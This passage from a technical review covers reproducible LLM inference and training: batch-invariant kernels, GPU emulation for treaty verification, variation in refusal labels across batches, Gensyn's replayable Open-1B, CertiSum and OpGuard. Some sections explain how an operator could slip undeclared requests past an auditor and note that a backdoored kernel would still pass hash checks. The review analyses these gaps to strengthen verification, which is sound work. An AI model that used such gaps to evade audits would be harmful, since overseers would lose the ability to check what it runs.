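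The pattern was much the same for every model and chip. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. However, Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues always used one. Neither result gives an evaluator a reliable rule for choosing a "safe" batch size.

### What repeatability costs

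Published figures for how much batch invariance increases running time range from 20% to several-fold, largely because they measure different things. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, for example, reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source serving program, and compares it with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab. The lab's figure comes from a test where running time rose from 26 to 42 seconds, using different software and much shorter answers than the SGLang tests. Each figure is relative to its own baseline, so the comparison doesn't show which system is faster.

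Percentages can also mislead because some measure extra time and others measure lost throughput, the amount of work done per second. Gond and colleagues measured a 56% fall in throughput, which means the same work takes more than twice as long, a bigger slowdown than a 61.5% increase in time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, for much larger models.

| Source | What the figure measures | Effect of batch-invariant kernels |
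|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Matrix multiplication alone, compared with cuBLAS | About 20% slower |
| Gond and colleagues | The same lab's matrix kernel, on shapes from an 8-billion-parameter model | Peak speed 63% lower |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 26 seconds becomes 42 (55 before the lab improved attention) |
| LMSYS | 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out, 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 24 to 46% more time with the two faster attention kernels |
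| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needs a repeatable answer | 931 tokens per second becomes 415 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds becomes 88.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Total throughput on large models | Up to 74% lower |

Two newer designs avoid most of the special kernels. Both rely on most ordinary kernels treating every position in a batch alike, so a request gets the same bits whenever the batch has the same shape. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own, then fill every generation batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries. With this method, the generation step in the table takes 32.6 milliseconds. The guarantee of identical bits holds only for the same hardware, software and layout.

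Gond and colleagues have the server generate text normally and then recheck it in blocks of fixed shape. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and only requests that ask for repeatable answers need the extra computation. This would suit a company that wants repeatable safety tests without slowing its ordinary traffic.

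### Predicting a GPU's bits on a CPU

An auditor who only wants to check an answer afterwards may not need special kernels at all. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted parties to an international AI agreement to be able to verify what is running on each other's chips. Cankaya ran two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or turning on any deterministic settings. Apart from the compressed models whose kernels use atomic additions, they repeated their results bit for bit whenever the following stayed the same:

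- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format in use
- the parallel layout
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the operator has to log one extra whole number per step. If the server processes new prompts and continues old answers in the same step, the operator also has to log the status and length of each request. The repeat tests included several mixture-of-experts models, with texts of about 120,000 tokens.

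The auditor may not own the same type of GPU, so Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps. It models the tensor cores in software and adds numbers in the same order as each GPU kernel. For exponentials, it looks up the GPU's result in a four-gigabyte table that covers every 32-bit input. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses among its kernels in no obvious pattern, so Cankaya had to catalogue which kernel it uses for each matrix shape.

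The evidence for the emulator is narrower than for the repeat tests. Cankaya tested it on one model, Qwen3-4B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, and did not emulate training. The emulator matched the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, bit for bit on four types of NVIDIA GPU. On an A100, it also matched about 71 million values from an attention block, and a full pass through all 36 layers for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100, cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't model for a text of 100 tokens, and 37.9% of the values in one layer's output differed.

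Exact matching can reveal discrepancies that approximate matching misses. When Cankaya replayed an A100's work on an H100 without emulation, the wrong attention implementation produced a discrepancy during prompt processing about ten times as large as the ordinary difference between the chips. The wrong batch size produced one only 1.08 times as large, too close to the ordinary difference to detect. An operator could therefore process undeclared requests alongside the declared ones, and an auditor who allowed for hardware differences would probably not notice.

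Emulation is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample of records. If an operator misreports a fraction f of its records, the chance of catching at least one false record in a sample of k is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Cankaya estimates that checking this many typical requests per day would take about three CPUs for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with emulation overhead.

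### Refusals that change

In a safety evaluation, the model answers a harmful request, and then another model or a set of text rules labels the answer as a refusal or as compliance. A label can change between runs because of deliberate sampling, rounding or the scorer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) isolated the effect of rounding by keeping the temperature at 0 and changing how the server batched the prompts. In three small models, 0.51% of the automatic safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the suspect cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in different words. This correction lowered the rate of changed safety labels to about 0.16%.

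A larger test on 15 models, with automatic scoring only, found rates between 0% and 2.39%. Safety labels changed about as often as other labels, and twice as many answers moved towards refusal as towards compliance. In a separate test with mixed batches, 28 of 31 changes went in the unsafe direction. So batching doesn't seem to make models consistently more or less safe, though it could still shift one model on one server consistently in either direction.

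Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. This time, 22 labels changed with standard kernels and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that the kernels caused those changes, but little evidence of how common they are, because Kadadekar chose the prompts for their instability. The models tested had at most three billion parameters, and larger ones could behave differently.

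Deliberate sampling has a much larger effect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 attempts. At temperature 1, where only the seed varied, 13% to 24% did.

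At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12% of prompts still received more than one label. This is far above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but Larsen used three labels and counted a prompt if its five answers didn't all get the same one, and no human checked the changes. Part of the variation came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled those answers inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0. Any evaluator who keeps the full answers can repeat this check.

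The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. In one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to each received the most common label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. A test of mostly borderline requests will therefore look much less repeatable than a test of flagrant ones, even for the same model.

### One seed or many samples

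Fixing the seed helps an evaluator reproduce a particular answer, for example to investigate a harmful reply that a user reported or to test whether a software update changed anything. The seed alone isn't enough, because other requests in the batch can affect both the probabilities and the random numbers that a request receives. SGLang's deterministic mode combines batch-invariant kernels with a separate seed for each request, which lets LMSYS repeat answers even above temperature 0.

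The prompt must also be identical. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changes at midnight. In the ReproFuse study, because some evaluations ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs until the researchers held the date constant.

Estimating how often a model complies with harmful requests calls for many samples, because a fixed seed only repeats one draw. Suppose a test has n prompts, the model complies with prompt i with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator takes k independent samples of each. The standard error of the measured compliance rate is

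(1/n) × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k)

If a model always refuses 400 of 500 prompts and complies with the other 100 half the time, its true compliance rate is 10%. The standard error is 1 percentage point with one sample per prompt and about 0.3 with ten. The overall rate is therefore fairly stable even with one sample, although each of those 100 prompts is equally likely to be labeled a refusal or a compliance. An evaluator needs more samples to identify which prompts are dangerous than to estimate the average.

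Larsen estimated how many seeds are needed for one model by comparing the labels from a few seeds with the most common label across all five. The label from a single seed matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three seeds at temperature 1 raised the agreement to 94.8%. These figures are probably too high, because the five seeds include the ones being tested.

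Detecting rare behaviour requires many more samples. If a model complies with a certain request 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. A persistent attacker can also sample repeatedly, so a refusal at temperature 0 is little evidence that the model will keep refusing when someone asks many times at a higher temperature.

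Yuan and colleagues recommend taking many random samples and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if the evaluator can do only one greedy run. In their bfloat16 tests of the reasoning model with the 9-point spread, the standard deviation between hardware configurations fell from 1.7 points when they averaged 16 random samples per problem to 0.4 points when they averaged 64. FP32 makes a single run easier to reproduce, but if the public service uses bfloat16, the FP32 run doesn't quite match the computation that users get. Kadadekar therefore advises testing refusals with the same batch settings and kernels as the service.

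## Training runs built to be replayed bit for bit

Repeating an evaluation exactly requires only a repeatable forward pass, while repeating training also requires, at every step, a repeatable backward pass, optimizer and data order, and the same sums across the whole cluster. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model that it trained so that outsiders could check the training by replay. Replay means re-executing all or part of a recorded run to see whether it gives the recorded result. Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to replay any step of the 48-GPU run on a single machine, even one with another maker's chip, and get the same bits.

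### Making different chips round alike

All of Open-1B's calculations go through RepOps, Gensyn's library of kernels for ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps adds the terms of each sum in the same order on every chip, even where another order would be faster. For the results to match, the chips must also round alike, so RepOps turns off fused multiply-adds. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. Donaghy and colleagues say their general rule is to match the least capable machine wherever machines differ.

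Division can also make a replay differ from the original run. An ordinary processor rounds a quotient correctly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the results can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two. For most of the run, Open-1B's training averaged gradients over six portions of the batch on each GPU, then over eight GPUs in each machine, then over six machines, so both divisions by six could differ. To prevent this, the original run and the replay both multiply by the same precomputed reciprocals.

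RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so a given weight gets the same starting value on any chip. An ordinary GPU generator splits the work across thousands of parallel threads, so the number at a given position depends on how the chip divides the work.

Matrix units were a bigger problem, because their rounding differs from chip to chip and software cannot change it. Open-1B mostly avoids this by using integers. In the main matrix multiplications of each layer, RepOps rounds both inputs to 8-bit integers and adds their products in a 32-bit integer. Integer addition does not round, and a 32-bit total has room for more than 100,000 of these products, so a matrix unit can add them in any order without changing the answer. The gradient for attention's queries, which GPUs often add up in whatever order its parts arrive, is summed in 64-bit fixed-point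 numbers, which also add without rounding.

Training in 8-bit numbers caused a separate problem. A quantizer, the routine that rounds values to integers, needs a step size, the distance between neighbouring levels. Gensyn first let training adjust the step sizes along with the weights. After about 2,000 steps, the size of the gradient in the model's first block rose above 1,000, while the other blocks trained normally. In the final run, the gradient of the whole model typically had a size of about 0.13. Stochastic rounding, the standard remedy, would have required repeatable random numbers inside the optimizer, so Gensyn instead recalculated each step size from the current weights at every step. This took about 2% of the running time, whereas abandoning 8-bit numbers would have slowed training by about 70%.

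### One list of training data

A replay also has to use the same text in the same order. Gensyn defined a single stream of data for the whole run before dividing it among GPUs. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions.

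The GPUs take windows in turn, so on 48 GPUs, GPU 0 reads windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. On 24 GPUs, it would read windows 0, 24, 48 and so on, but each training step would still cover the same windows. To restart the stream anywhere, the program needs only a small record containing the number of documents taken from each source, the generator's state and the unfinished window.

This part of the design no longer requires special software. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader, made for an ordinary training library, that also keeps each step's batch identical on different numbers of GPUs, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

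Identical batches can still produce different bits. A cluster of 24 GPUs would put different windows together on each GPU, so it would sum the gradients in different groups. An Open-1B replay therefore has to emulate the original 48 GPUs, whatever machine it runs on.

### Replaying 48 GPUs on one device

The cluster adds gradients at three levels. Each GPU first adds up the gradients from its own portions of the batch. Within a machine, each of the eight GPUs is responsible for one eighth of the weights. It collects the others' gradients for those weights and adds the eight contributions in order of GPU number. Moving numbers around never changes them, so only this last addition needs a fixed order. Then the six machines combine their totals in pairs:

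((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

NVIDIA's communication library would have been faster, but the order in which it adds gradients depends on the shape of the cluster. When Gensyn added the same gradients on one device, the result differed from the library's by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to fail a bitwise check.

After each step, every GPU computes a state hash of its data, gradients, weights and optimizer state. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. Gensyn published the hashes for every step. To replay a step from the main part of the run, an auditor starts with the saved state from just before it, and the program takes the place of each GPU in turn:

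1. It calculates the gradients for GPU 0's six portions of the batch, scales each by one sixth and adds them.
2. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total, and divides the total by eight. That gives the first machine's gradient.
3. It repeats this for the other five machines and adds their gradients in the pairs shown above, as soon as both members of a pair are ready.
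4. It divides by six, lets the optimizer update the weights and compares the outcome with the published record.

Adding pairs of gradients early saves memory. A full gradient for Open-1B takes about 6.4 gigabytes in FP32, and the program keeps in memory only the two it is currently adding, with the others on disk.

Replay time is harder to reduce. On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, Open-1B trained at about 42,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one step of 4.7 million tokens and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Gensyn released a checkpoint only every 100 steps, so checking the last step before a checkpoint means also replaying the 99 before it, which would take about a day in total. Consumer hardware would be slower still. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check different steps.

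### The run and its price

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run used 48 H100s for 27.8 days and a single seed, 42. The training program skipped ten of the steps under a rule, fixed in advance, that it would skip five updates if the gradient exceeded a set size. A replay can follow this rule and skip the same steps, which it could not do if an engineer had intervened without recording the decision.

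Engineering problems interrupted the run six times. Each restart began from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals to validate the restart. This is good evidence of run-to-run determinism, but it covers only a small part of the run. If the checkpoints were 100 steps apart, the six restarts repeated at most about 600 steps, or less than 1% of the total. The comparisons also used the same cluster. Donaghy and colleagues report no replay of a full training step on another type of chip or, as Rhyner and colleagues note, on a different number of devices. The method should allow both, and a replay on different hardware is the test that matters most to an outside auditor.

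Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by comparing Open-1B with the same model in standard 16-bit PyTorch, using the same recipe and data. PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast on one machine and 5.2 times as fast on six. The gap was smaller on six machines because the network between them was slow, which hurt PyTorch more than RepOps. Neither figure includes hashing, which added about six seconds to every step because it ran on a CPU instead of the GPUs. With hashing, the ratio on six machines is about 6.7. PyTorch could have finished the run in about four days.

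Fixing the order of sums causes an even larger slowdown than these figures show, because they compare RepOps in 8-bit arithmetic with PyTorch in 16-bit. When both used bfloat16, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine.

Open-1B is also a weaker model than its closest counterpart, OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It averaged 50.1 on a standard set of ten tasks, against 61.5 for OLMo, although it did better on one set of science questions (36.2 against 26.1). OLMo 2 1B trained on four trillion tokens, ten times as many, so we can't tell from these scores how much the reproducible arithmetic hurt. The comparison with PyTorch is more informative because the data were the same. By the end, the two losses had drifted about 0.2 apart, which means the typical probability that the two models gave to the correct next token differed by a factor of about 1.2.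 The 8-bit format is the likely cause. Fixing the order of the sums should not make a model worse by itself, but it made training too slow for Gensyn to use a wider format or more data.

### Trusting the library

Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary. Gensyn released the training code and a program for running audits. But an auditor who cannot inspect the RepOps kernels has to trust that they calculate what Gensyn says they do, because two machines running them can produce identical results that are wrong.

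This worry is realistic, because it nearly happened by accident. In an earlier attempt, the 8-bit backward pass of attention returned zero for every query gradient, which showed up as a slow rise in the gradients from about 116 billion tokens onward. A replay would have produced matching hashes at every step, since the faulty kernel gave the same zeros each time. The hashes would also match if someone had hidden a backdoor in a kernel.

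If an independently written library reproduced Gensyn's hashes, that would be a much stronger check. Its programmers would need to know the exact order of every sum in every kernel. Until someone builds one, a successful replay shows that the declared data and Gensyn's software produced the released weights. That would still rule out a lot, including secret training data.

### Sums that do not round

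CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues released in November 2026, instead lets each chip add numbers in any order and makes sure that the additions do not round. Older methods of exact summation can be 16 times slower than ordinary matrix multiplication because they do extra work for every sum. CertiSum does the extra work only where it might be needed, which it can do because it uses very coarse numbers.

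In the 4-bit format MXFP4, each number is one of 15 values (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6) multiplied by a scale. The scale is a power of two that 32 neighbouring numbers share. If half the smallest scale in a row serves as the unit, every number in that row is a whole number of units. A dot product of two rows is then

s = λ × Σ aₖbₖ

where aₖ and bₖ are whole numbers and λ is the product of the two units. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. CertiSum checks whether

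T = Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

A partial total contains some of the products, so it always lies between −T and T, whichever ones the chip has added so far. If T is below 2²⁴, FP32 can hold every possible partial total exactly and nothing rounds. (λ must also be neither too large nor too small for FP32's range.)

For example, if the rows are (3, 0.5, −4, 1.5) and (2, 6, 1, −3) and all scales equal 1, the unit is 0.5. The rows become (6, 1, −8, 3) and (4, 12, 2, −6), and λ is 0.25. The products are 24, 12, −16 and −18, which add up to 2, so the dot product is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. T is 70, so any order of addition gives the same bits.

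The condition fails for the products 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. Adding them from left to right in FP32 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two large products first gives 1, the correct total. A test of the final sum alone would miss this problem because the total is so small, but T is over 33 million, so a test of T catches it.

When the scales are equal, no product can exceed 12 × 12 = 144 units, so a row would need more than 116,000 numbers to break the condition. The rows in these models are much shorter, so failures come from rows whose scales differ widely. In a 200-step training test on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met the condition.

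### Checking, repairing and merging

Calculating T for every result would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records three numbers for each row when it converts the row to 4 bits: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). Then

T ≤ the smallest of LₐM_b, MₐL_b and √(QₐQ_b)

In the example, the three bounds are 216, 192 and about 148. The last is far below 2²⁴, so CertiSum can certify the result, that is, accept the hardware's answer as exact. One row takes part in thousands of dot products, and the same three numbers are used in all of them. If these bounds are too loose, CertiSum tries the same formulas on blocks of 32 numbers, and then uses the matrix unit to add up the absolute values of the products.

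CertiSum recalculates any result that still fails. It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass, use 64-bit floating point (which holds whole numbers up to 2⁵³), or fall back on a very long integer. In the layers' forward multiplications, between 0.02% and 1% of the results that CertiSum had left to the ordinary hardware needed this repair.

When several GPUs share a sum, each keeps its part as an exact whole number. They add these whole numbers and round once at the end. Rounding earlier would bring the problem back. For example, a GPU holding 16,777,217 would send 16,777,216, and the missing 1 could matter if another GPU's contribution cancelled the rest. CertiSum also forms the blocks of 32 from each number's position in the complete matrix, so a new layout cannot change a number's neighbours or scale.

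Attention takes more care because the usual kernel rescales its sums whenever a higher score appears, so the result depends on the order in which it processes the text. CertiSum uses a reference value that does not depend on that order, computes the sums in the numerator and denominator of the weighted average exactly, and divides once. The exponentials must still match across chips, but the coarse format helps because they only need to round to the same 4-bit value. CertiSum skips certification for attention and for most of the weight-gradient calculation, and sends both straight to its exact kernels, which do 46 to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

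The proof depends on the hardware because matrix units can cut off the last digits when they add. CertiSum needs them to keep at least 24 significant binary digits, which Rhyner and colleagues treat as an assumption to test on each chip. Khattak and Mikaitis found that NVIDIA's B200 keeps 25 digits after the binary point, which would be enough, but that figure applies to 16-bit inputs.

### Two hundred identical steps

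To test CertiSum across manufacturers, Rhyner and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, first with one GPU of each type and then with four. They did this once with web text and once with source code. For each dataset, all four setups produced identical losses at every step and identical final weights and optimizer states. With the manufacturers' own 4-bit kernels, the AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest was 20%.

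The four GPUs in that test shared the work without splitting any sums between them, so a second test on AMD chips changed the layout during training. The job started on one GPU and changed layout every 40 steps, moving to data parallelism on four GPUs, context parallelism on two, tensor parallelism on four and data parallelism on two. At all 200 steps, the losses matched those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. A version of the same program without exact sums diverged at step 41, immediately after the first change.

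CertiSum took 11.8% to 60.5% longer per step than that inexact version at the larger input sizes, and up to 77.3% longer at smaller ones. Because four-bit arithmetic is fast, CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training at the larger sizes, and up to 1.24 times faster. Steps on source code took 16 to 22% longer than steps on web text, mostly because they needed more checking, repair and exact calculation. All the timings come from AMD chips, with at most four GPUs.

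These runs are very short. The test across manufacturers used about 820,000 tokens, and Open-1B's training used roughly half a million times as many. The short length matters less than it would for a purely experimental result, because CertiSum has a proof that every accepted step is exact if its assumptions hold. A longer run would mainly test the code and the assumptions, including repair methods that may seldom have been used in 200 steps. It would also show whether the 4-bit recipe produces a good model, which 200 steps from an already trained model cannot show.

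### Weaker guarantees at lower cost

Many developers need less than this. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is designed to let training jobs in a shared cluster gain or lose GPUs without changing the model. The user chooses a fixed number of logical workers, for example four. With four GPUs, each runs one worker. With two, each runs two workers in turn, and the system adds the gradients by worker number instead of by GPU. Open-1B's replay uses the same method when one device replaces 48.

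Li and colleagues found another source of variation in the way PyTorch groups gradients before sending them. PyTorch can regroup them after a restart, so EasyScale saves the grouping in the checkpoint. To move between types of NVIDIA GPU, EasyScale also uses the same algorithms and thread counts on all of them, which rules out some of the fastest kernels. According to Rhyner and colleagues, EasyScale's overhead is less than 1% on one type of GPU but up to 236% across types, for image models.

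The 2022 experiments also show why average accuracy is a poor test of whether two models match. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with two earlier systems that let the number of GPUs vary. With one of them, overall accuracy varied by up to 2.8%, but accuracy on individual classes by up to 17.3%. Those systems also adjusted settings such as the learning rate, so rounding was not the only cause of the variation.

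NVIDIA promises only run-to-run determinism from Megatron Core's deterministic mode. According to the reproducibility guide for vime, a reinforcement-learning tool that uses this mode, the user removes FlashAttention-3, forbids nondeterministic kernels, fixes cuBLAS's working memory and makes the communication library always use a ring algorithm. Rhyner and colleagues put the overhead at 2%. They also list RepDL, a library for FP32 training that is meant to produce identical bits on different hardware, but they say it supports this only partially and give no overhead figure.

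| System | Same setup, run again | New layout | New type of chip | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | Yes | No | No | 2% |
| EasyScale | Yes | Number of data-parallel GPUs | Some NVIDIA GPUs | Under 1%; up to 236% across GPU types |
| RepDL | Partly | Not addressed | Partly | None given |
| Open-1B | Yes, at restarts | Replay imitates the original layout | By design, with no full-step replay reported | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower, without hashing |
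| CertiSum | Yes | Data, tensor and context parallelism | AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 | 11.8 to 60.5% more time at larger input sizes |

The overheads are measured against different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking. For example, CertiSum's percentage is relative to 4-bit training, and Open-1B's slowdown is relative to 16-bit training. Still, making a run repeatable on the developer's own machines adds little overhead, while letting someone else repeat it on different machines adds a lot or, in CertiSum's case, works with only one number format.

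### Larger runs

NVIDIA's engineers have benchmarked Megatron Core on a model almost 290 times the size of Open-1B, with 128 times as many GPUs. Some of Gensyn's methods would not work well at that scale. Its pairing method sends the whole gradient at every exchange, and the number of exchanges grows with the number of machines. On six machines it already took 3.5 times as long as NVIDIA's library. With 1,024 machines there would be ten exchanges, so each machine would send about five times as much data as in a ring. Gensyn could probably avoid this by exchanging data between machines the way it does inside each one, where every GPU collects its share of the gradient and adds it in order.

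Running time is a more basic obstacle. A training run that normally takes 90 days would take over 15 months at Open-1B's slowdown. CertiSum would add 11 to 54 days to that run if its overhead stayed the same from four GPUs to thousands, but nobody has measured whether it does. Neither project used a mixture-of-experts model, so expert parallelism also remains untested. DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote deterministic kernels for a much larger model, but that is different from letting an outsider replay the run on another maker's chips. Nobody appears to have published such a replay for a frontier-size model.

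Neither project has reproduced a safety-relevant outcome. Gensyn's Open-1B is a base model without the post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and CertiSum's training tests used ordinary text and code. Replaying reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model's own answers become training data and the replay has to regenerate them exactly. CertiSum has passed one small test of regenerating answers exactly. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 general-knowledge questions one at a time on one GPU, then in batches of four on one GPU and on four GPUs. With CertiSum, all 32 answers, each 64 tokens long, stayed the same. With deterministic bfloat16, three answers changed in the batches on one GPU and seven changed in the batches on four.

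## What production training and reinforcement learning show

Companies that train very large models use bitwise repeatability mainly for debugging on their own machines. In 2022, Google described a repeatable training system for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's engineers could resume training from any PaLM checkpoint and get bitwise identical results, but only by constraining the entire hardware and software stack. In a company with several generations of chips, one library upgrade can break this repeatability.

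### Deterministic kernels at full scale

The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Open-1B, and its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. They wanted pretraining, post-training and inference to agree bit for bit, so their kernels had to be batch-invariant as well as repeatable.

During generation, a GPU finishes sooner if several of its processing units share the attention calculation for one text, but the usual way of sharing changes the order in which numbers are added. Giving each text to a single unit keeps the order fixed but can leave much of the chip idle. With 100 units and 110 texts, for example, 90 units would sit idle in the second round. DeepSeek's engineers wrote two kernels to address this. The first handles full rounds, with one unit per text. The second handles the last, partly filled round and spreads each text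 over several units, but it adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so both kernels produce the same bits for a given text.

For matrix multiplication, the engineers replaced cuBLAS with their own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases. They report that, after further tuning, DeepGEMM matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases. One multiplication has only 24 outputs per token, too few to keep the chip busy without split-K, so they kept it there and wrote a second kernel to add the partial sums in a fixed order.

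With expert parallelism, several GPUs can write to the same memory buffer on another GPU at once during the backward pass, and where each piece of data lands can depend on which arrives first. DeepSeek prevents this by having each GPU work out the order of its tokens beforehand and by putting data from different GPUs into separate buffers.

DeepSeek's developers describe the overhead of these kernels as minimal. That is plausible, since *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

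DeepSeek does not appear to have published a replay. An outsider attempting one would also need the training data, intermediate checkpoints and a record, such as state hashes, to compare against.

### Finding the first wrong number

OpGuard, ByteDance's debugging system, compares a suspect run with a reference run. Zhou and colleagues first fix the seeds, the data order, the library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their sums. They leave custom kernels alone, because they regard any kernel whose bits depend on thread timing as faulty. By that standard, a custom kernel with ordinary atomic additions has a bug even if its results are accurate. The comparison then takes three steps:

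1. A short trial run identifies points that every correct version of the program must pass through, such as the input and output of an attention block.
2. During the main run, OpGuard reduces the tensor (the array of numbers) at each of these points to a short fingerprint.
3. Afterwards, it lines up the two records, finds the longest opening stretch in which the fingerprints match, and reports the first point where they differ.

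The fingerprint combines all the numbers in a tensor using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so 0110 XOR 0011 is 0101. Changing any single bit in the tensor changes the fingerprint. Unlike a rounded sum, the fingerprint doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so engineers can compare runs that divide the same tensor differently among GPUs.

The faulty kernel that took up five days of ByteDance's developers' time had a race condition, so its result depended on which thread wrote to memory first. The kernel calculates gradients for the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and it corrupted the table only for rare patterns of tokens. The loss matched that of a correct run exactly up to step 3,080, and by the next step the error was spreading to other GPUs. In a later run, the same bug appeared around step 1,535. An early version of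 OpGuard identified the first operation that read the corrupted table, and one more test led to the kernel. The kernel is part of PyTorch and had contained the bug for seven years.

ByteDance's engineers had used OpGuard on 20 production bugs by the time of the paper. In the 11 cases with reliable records, diagnosing the bug by hand took four hours to 14 days. The engineers estimate that OpGuard took 5 to 30 minutes. In one case, the program overwrote the optimizer's step counter when it resumed from a checkpoint, so the resumed run diverged from the original, and the same bug would make an honest replay fail.

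These cases also show that ignoring small numerical differences can make bugs harder to locate. When Zhou and colleagues removed the determinism controls and ignored differences below 0.001, OpGuard pinpointed only 7 of the 20 bugs. With a tolerance of 0.00001, it pinpointed 10.

Full fingerprinting nearly doubles training time, and the standard mode adds 25 to 45%, so engineers use them when rerunning a suspicious stretch of training. A lighter mode that checks only the data GPUs send to one another adds about 1% or less and can run all the time. It has found at least 21 machines that made calculation errors despite passing the manufacturers' health checks.

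### Chips that miscalculate

Engineers call such errors silent data corruption, because the hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta's report of six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents detected in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At that rate, Open-1B's whole run of about 32,000 GPU-hours had less than a 2% chance of an incident, so small replayable runs have hardly tested this problem.

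Screening the chips beforehand is not enough. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, partly because a fault may appear only with particular input numbers. Meta (2025) reports that its periodic tests take 45 to 60 days to cover its whole fleet, about as long as the Llama 3 run lasted.

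Deterministic software can't prevent these errors, because it relies on the chip always giving the same result for the same operation and inputs. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew was faulty, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it many times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but in rare cases the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

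In another ByteDance case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in at least six of them, at different steps, while others ran normally. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that produced a wrong tensor ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

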